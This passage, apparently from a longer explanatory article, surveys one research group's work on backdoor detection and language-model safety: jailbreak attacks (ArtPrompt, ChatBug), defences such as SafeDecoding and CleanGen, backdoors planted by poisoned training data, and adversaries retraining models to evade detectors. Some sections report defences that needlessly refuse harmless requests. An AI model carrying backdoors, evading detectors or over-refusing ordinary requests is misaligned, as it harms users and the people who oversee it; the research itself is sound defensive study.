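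So the game is useful mainly when inspection costs are high, and this comparison covers only one attack, with costs the researchers chose. The defender must also know a lot in advance, including the likely entrances and targets, how often inspections go wrong, and that exactly one flow is malicious.

### Detecting a hidden trigger

Many developers download a model that somebody else has trained, which gives an adversary another way in. He can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model may read traffic signs correctly until someone puts a small sticker on a stop sign, which it then reads as a speed limit. (The lab has since studied backdoors in language models too.)

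Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *MDTD*, describe a detector that leaves the backdoor in place and tries to catch the inputs that trigger it. They start from the observation that a trigger usually pushes the model towards its answer so strongly that it takes a larger change to the input to alter that answer. MDTD works in two steps:

- It uses the standard methods for making adversarial examples to estimate the smallest change that would alter the model's answer.
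- It compares this distance with those for a few hundred inputs known to be clean, and rejects the input if the distance is unusual.

The user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. One version of MDTD doesn't need access to the model's internals either.

The team tested six triggers on each of five image collections. Their score combines the share of triggered inputs detected with the share of clean inputs accepted, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the six triggers for one version of MDTD and the two strongest competing methods. One of these, STRIP, blends the input with clean images to check whether the model's answer stays the same. The other checks the image for unusual frequencies.

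| Images | MDTD | STRIP | Frequency detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.88–0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 0.77–0.93 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.69–0.70 |
| Traffic signs | 0.74–0.92 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.71–0.99 |
| House numbers | 0.86–0.94 | 0.63–0.87 | 0.99 |
| Flowers | 0.08–0.93 | 0.45–0.88 | 0 |

Rajabi and colleagues write that MDTD scores highest in almost all cases, but their figures show it doing so in only 20 of 30, even when the best of its three versions is counted each time. It is more consistent than the frequency detector, which failed completely on flowers and needs the whole training set. But the version of MDTD in the table scored only 0.08 on flower pictures with a white square, which the team attributes to white flowers in some of the clean pictures. The version that doesn't need the model's internals scored even lower, 0.03,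 on flowers with a nearly invisible trigger. MDTD also works on sound and on graphs such as molecular structures, which many rivals can't handle, but on spoken commands it rejected at least a fifth of the clean recordings.

The team also considered an adversary who knows about MDTD and retrains his model to evade it. In one test, the adversary made clean inputs look more like triggered ones. This lowered MDTD's scores, but the stronger version of the attack also reduced the model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from about 80% to 40% or less, a drop that a user would probably notice.

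The other test, in which the adversary trains the model to give the right answer for half of the triggered images, is more worrying. This training makes the model's response to the trigger less extreme. MDTD still worked fairly well for most triggers, but its score for the white square fell from 0.77 to 0.16. The model's accuracy stayed at 80%, and the trigger still worked 71% of the time. The team calls such attacks impractical because the trigger works less often than before, but 71% would probably be enough for an adversary who can try more than once.

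### The ACTION Institute

In the game against the intruder, the defender knows a lot about his opponent. Poovendran's part of the ACTION Institute is meant to deal with cases where the defender lacks that knowledge. Giovanni Vigna of the University of California, Santa Barbara, directs the institute, which started on 1 June 2023. It aims to build AI security agents, programs that learn to detect and respond to attacks alongside human experts.

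At the launch, the Washington team that Poovendran leads also included the computer scientist Sewoong Oh. Their task was to model the contest between these agents and adversaries whose behaviour nobody knows in advance, and to develop algorithms for training the agents. Poovendran told the University of Washington that this would give the agents "a powerful mechanism for reasoning about adversarial engagement". He expected the agents to defend computers against complex attacks "in cooperation with humans".

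The ACTION Institute's best-publicised result from Poovendran's group is a pair of benchmarks for evaluating AI, JobBench and Agents' Last Exam. Yuetai Li, one of his doctoral students, helped build them, working with two of the institute's undergraduates. According to the institute, Meta and OpenAI both cited the benchmarks when they launched new flagship models on the same day in 2026. The citations are good evidence that the benchmarks are useful to AI companies, but little evidence of whether the promised agents can defend a network.

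Other work is closer to the original aim. Models that detect attacks often stop working when moved to a different network, and in summer 2026 Bell Chen, from the University of Washington, studied this problem at Georgia Tech. Shellphish, a team with roots in Vigna's laboratory, reached the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, though the credit belongs more to Santa Barbara than to Poovendran's group.

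The ACTION Institute still listed its three original funders as supporters in mid-2026. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, listed the National Science Foundation's award at about $8.3 million as of August 2024, with an end date of 31 May 2028. That is less than half of the institute's five-year budget of $20 million, probably because the foundation releases such money in instalments and the other two funders pay part of the total.

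## Safety of language models since 2023

Since 2023, Poovendran's group has published attacks on language models and defences against them. Fengqing Jiang of the University of Washington led two of the attack papers. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that safety training can miss a harmful request written in an unusual form. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traced a weakness shared by many chat models to the fixed format in which they receive conversations.

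SafeDecoding, the defence that other researchers have retested, works on decoding. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability, and decoding is the step that picks one. Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak reduces that likelihood. SafeDecoding tries to undo the jailbreak's effect just before the model picks a token.

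### Steering the first two tokens

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) first examined the token probabilities of models under attack. In their example from Vicuna, an open chatbot, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token. But "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, were still among the leading candidates, so the jailbreak had outweighed the safety training without erasing it.

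To bring the refusals back, the team trained a copy of the model to refuse more readily. They asked the original model 36 harmful questions from 18 categories, sampled its responses, and used GPT-4 to keep only the explicit refusals. Training the copy on these refusals, at most 72 of them, took less than a minute. Refusals from other sources would have worked less well, because training on unfamiliar text changes which words a model is likely to produce, and the two versions might then agree only on tokens that make no sense in context.

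The two versions run side by side. At each step SafeDecoding goes down both ranked lists of tokens until at least five tokens appear on both, and considers only those. If the original gives a candidate the probability $p$ and the tuned copy gives it $p'$, its new score is

$$P = p + \alpha\,(p' - p)$$

The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. An $\alpha$ of 0 gives the original model's probabilities, and an $\alpha$ of 1 gives the copy's. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between the two models, and the team used 3.

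Take an invented example with $\alpha = 2$:

| First token | Original model | Tuned copy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 2 × (−0.1) = 0.4 |
| "I" (opening a refusal) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

The refusal now leads, although each version alone would have given "Sure" a higher probability. With the team's setting of 3, the refusal would lead by 0.6 to 0.3. When a request is harmless, the two versions usually give similar probabilities, so the formula changes little.

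SafeDecoding does this only for the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest. Earlier research had found that a model tends to comply if its response starts by agreeing, so the opening matters most. Doing this for every token would also take more time and could make the model too cautious.

### The 2024 results

The team tested five open models, each with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), against six published attacks. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a set list. Because a response without those phrases can still be harmless, they also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each response from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The table gives simple averages over the six attacks.

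| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SafeDecoding | Harm, undefended | Harm, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 4% | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Guanaco | 85% | 9% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Falcon | 82% | 6% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Dolphin | 92% | 56% | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The defence had little effect on helpfulness or speed. On MT-bench, a standard test of helpfulness marked out of 10, Vicuna's score went from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generating a token took 7% longer with Vicuna and 3% longer with Llama 2. Vicuna's tuned copy, used alone, scored only 3.46 on MT-bench and also refused harmless requests.

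The clear exception is Dolphin, an "uncensored" model. One attack succeeded every time with or without SafeDecoding, and the average harm score of the responses rose from 3.04 to 3.60 when SafeDecoding was used. This is probably because SafeDecoding can only amplify refusals that a model still has some chance of producing, and Dolphin has few of those.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model sometimes refuses and then complies anyway. They call these cases rare, but they found 31 in 250 responses, about 12%. Because they use a list of refusal phrases to identify blocked attacks, they also count these responses as blocked, so the success rates in the table are probably somewhat too low. On Guanaco, for example, one attack's measured success fell to 2% while its harm score stayed at 2.54.

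All six attacks also predated the defence. The team expected adversaries to design new attacks against it, and suggested making these harder by randomly varying $\alpha$ and the number of tokens the defence is applied to.

### How SafeDecoding has fared since

Later attacks have done better against SafeDecoding. In the 2024 tests, no attack on Llama 2 with SafeDecoding succeeded more than 4% of the time. *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) reports an attack that succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 77% without SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding did more for the newer Llama 3, cutting the attack's success rate from 76% to 35.5%.

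Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough retest in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*. They compared 16 defences on two newer models, run as agents with tools and memory. On Llama 3.1, they tried nine attacks with 50 harmful requests each. The attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average without a defence and 17.6% with SafeDecoding. One attack that SafeDecoding had stopped completely on Vicuna in 2024 now succeeded 44% of the time with SafeDecoding and 42% without a defence.

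Eleven of the other 15 defences blocked more attacks than SafeDecoding, which refused 6.4% of harmless requests. Ten of the eleven refused at least 16% of harmless requests, and two of those ten refused all of them. The eleventh, SafeProbing, also monitors the model while it writes. It refused the same 6.4% of harmless requests as SafeDecoding and let 5.1% of attacks through, so it was the better choice on Llama 3.1.

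Mia and colleagues also gave both models 200 openly harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, with no jailbreak:

| | Llama 3.1, undefended | Llama 3.1, SafeDecoding | Qwen3.5, undefended | Qwen3.5, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.0% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Usefulness score | 76% | 75% | 76% | 57% |
| Response time (seconds) | 13.6 | 14.6 | 72.4 | 32.0 |

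Here SafeDecoding gave no benefit on harmful requests, because both models already refused nearly all of them, and it made Qwen3.5 considerably less useful. Qwen3.5 normally reasons at length before it answers, using about 1,020 tokens per request, but with SafeDecoding it used about 11. Changing the first two tokens probably stopped the model from starting to reason, which would also explain the faster responses. The 2024 tests could not have revealed this problem, because none of the models tested then reasoned at length before answering.

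Developers of competing defences have raised other objections. *TrajGuard* (2026) lists the burden of training separate safety models as a weakness of this kind of defence, though the training takes only a minute. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) points to unnecessary refusals and poor transfer between models, and the results on Qwen3.5 support both criticisms.

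### Overruling a backdoor

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also compares two models during decoding, but to stop backdoors rather than jailbreaks. The adversary plants a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a model's training data. When a request contains the trigger, the model might recommend a particular brand or add a line to a program. The user who downloads the model knows neither the trigger nor the adversary's goal.

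CleanGen checks the downloaded model against a reference model, which can be weaker but must not contain the same adversary's backdoor. For each token it computes a suspicion score:

$$s = \frac{\text{probability in the downloaded model}}{\text{probability in the reference model}}$$

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with the reference model's choice. For example, if the downloaded model gives a brand name a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 80 and CleanGen replaces the name. It would keep the name if the reference model gave it 0.3, because the score would be below 3. A token can't reach the threshold if the reference model gives it a probability above 0.05.

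Unlike SafeDecoding, CleanGen has to check the whole response, because the adversary's text can appear anywhere in it. To save time, it checks four tokens at once. When CleanGen replaces a token, the downloaded model rewrites whatever came after that token.

The team tested five backdoor attacks on 7-billion-parameter models. The attacks succeeded 20% to 77% of the time without a defence and at most 3% of the time with CleanGen. CleanGen lowered the models' MT-bench scores by at most 0.04 points and increased the time to generate a token by 30% on average. The strongest alternative, which removes some of the model's connections and retrains the rest, reduced attack success to between 0% and 12% but lowered MT-bench scores by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

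CleanGen's main weakness is the choice of reference model. It still worked when the reference model had a backdoor from a different adversary, with attack success rates of 5% or less. But an adversary who poisons a popular public dataset could affect both models, which would then give the adversary's tokens similar probabilities. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Models that reason before they answer

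By early 2025, several companies had released models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can contain harmful content even when the model refuses a dangerous request, since the model can work through the request in detail first. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1, show their reasoning to the user.

In *SafeChain* (2025), Jiang, Xu and colleagues tested 12 such models on 310 plain harmful requests and 250 jailbreaks. They first compared four automatic judges with human ratings of 272 responses and chose the best, which agreed with people 88% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 responded safely to 84.7% of the plain requests but only 62.8% of the jailbreaks. No model exceeded 67.2% on the jailbreaks. In 22% of the R1 family's responses to plain requests, the answer was safe but the reasoning was not.

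The team then varied how long the models reasoned. R1-7B, a small model in the R1 family, responded safely to 36.4% of plain requests. Making it reason for longer raised this only slightly, to 42.2%. Making it skip its reasoning entirely raised it to 99.7%, but this gives up the ability that people use such a model for.

SafeChain is a set of 40,000 training examples intended to make reasoning models safer without this loss. The researchers had a larger R1 model respond five times to each of 50,000 requests, both harmful and harmless. They kept a request only if all five responses were safe, then picked one of the five at random. For comparison, they trained the same small model on the same requests with GPT-3.5's responses, which contain no reasoning.

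| R1-7B | Safe on plain requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| Trained on GPT-3.5's responses | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| Trained on SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |

(The plain requests and the jailbreaks cover different subjects, so the two safety columns are not directly comparable.)

SafeChain preserved the model's coding ability, as intended, but improved safety only modestly, and the model still gave unsafe responses to almost half of the plain harmful requests. The comparison shows a severe trade-off between safety and ability in these small models, which SafeChain only partly avoids.

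Newer reasoning models seem to refuse openly harmful requests much more often. In the 2026 retest, Qwen3.5, with just four billion parameters, answered only 3.7% of such requests without any added defence. The requests and the judge were different, so this is only a rough comparison. A low rate on plain requests is also weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 answered even fewer of the plain requests, yet one of the nine attacks succeeded against it 76% of the time.

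### Hazardous scientific knowledge

Most of the requests in older safety tests need little expertise to understand. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models also refuse harmful requests that use technical language. It contains 3,000 requests, 500 each from chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The team took hazardous terms from US government, United Nations and other international rules, added technical synonyms, and used a language model to write varied requests based on these terms.

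Of the 26 models evaluated, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 84.9% of the requests and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer did better, but only up to a point. Open models specialised in a science did especially badly.

The result for DeepSeek-R1 is almost the reverse of that in the SafeChain study, where it responded safely to 84.7% of plain harmful requests. This suggests that its safety training covered familiar kinds of harm much better than technical ones. But part of the gap comes from how the team built the benchmark. They tested candidate requests on three small, weakly protected models and designed the process to exclude requests that all three handled safely. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing models but probably overstate how often a typical dangerous question would succeed. They also measure only whether a response breaks the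 rules, not whether its instructions would work.

Both headline figures are for models from early 2025, so they are poor evidence about current ones. The benchmark should stay useful longer, because anyone can run it on a new model. A sample of 300 requests ranks models almost exactly as the full set does.

### Requests that depend on a picture

Xu and colleagues had left open whether SafeDecoding's approach would work for models that also take images. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted the general idea to questions whose safety depends on a picture, such as how to run faster when the photograph shows a cliff edge. Their method, SafeCoDe, compares the model's predictions for the real picture and a version obscured by noise to find the tokens that depend on the picture. A second model judges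 whether the situation is safe, and SafeCoDe uses that judgment to make refusals more or less likely in the first few tokens. With Qwen3-VL, the share of unsafe situations handled correctly in conversation rose from 13% to 37%, so the model still missed most of them. Unnecessary refusals on a separate test fell from 24% to 6%, and responses took 15–24% longer.

### Who did the work

Poovendran is the last author of SafeDecoding, CleanGen, SafeChain, SoSBench, ArtPrompt and ChatBug, but younger colleagues led them. Zhangchen Xu is the first author of SafeDecoding, Yuetai Li of CleanGen, and Fengqing Jiang of the other four. Luyao Niu, also at Washington, co-wrote all six.

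Researchers at other institutions also contributed to several of the papers. Jinyuan Jia of Pennsylvania State University and Bill Yuchen Lin, then at the Allen Institute for AI, co-wrote SafeDecoding. Jiang shares first authorship of SoSBench with Fengbo Ma of the University of Georgia, and Poovendran is corresponding author with Ma's colleague Zhen Xiang. SafeCoDe came mainly from the University of Notre Dame, where its first and last authors, Zheyuan Liu and Meng Jiang, work. Poovendran is the sixth of its seven authors.

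The same caution applies to papers outside this group of seven. The machine-compiled bibliography lists Poovendran as an author of *BadChain* (2024), on backdoors in models that reason step by step, but Xiang is its first author and Bo Li its last. *ZebraLogic* (2025), on the limits of logical reasoning in language models, has Lin as first author and Yejin Choi as last.

Safety is only part of the group's work on language models. By June 2025 the bibliography had seven entries for that year, all about language models. Only *ChatBug* and *SafeChain* were mainly about safety or security. The other five dealt with reasoning and with how to produce good training data. They include *KodCode*, a collection of programming problems, and *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*.
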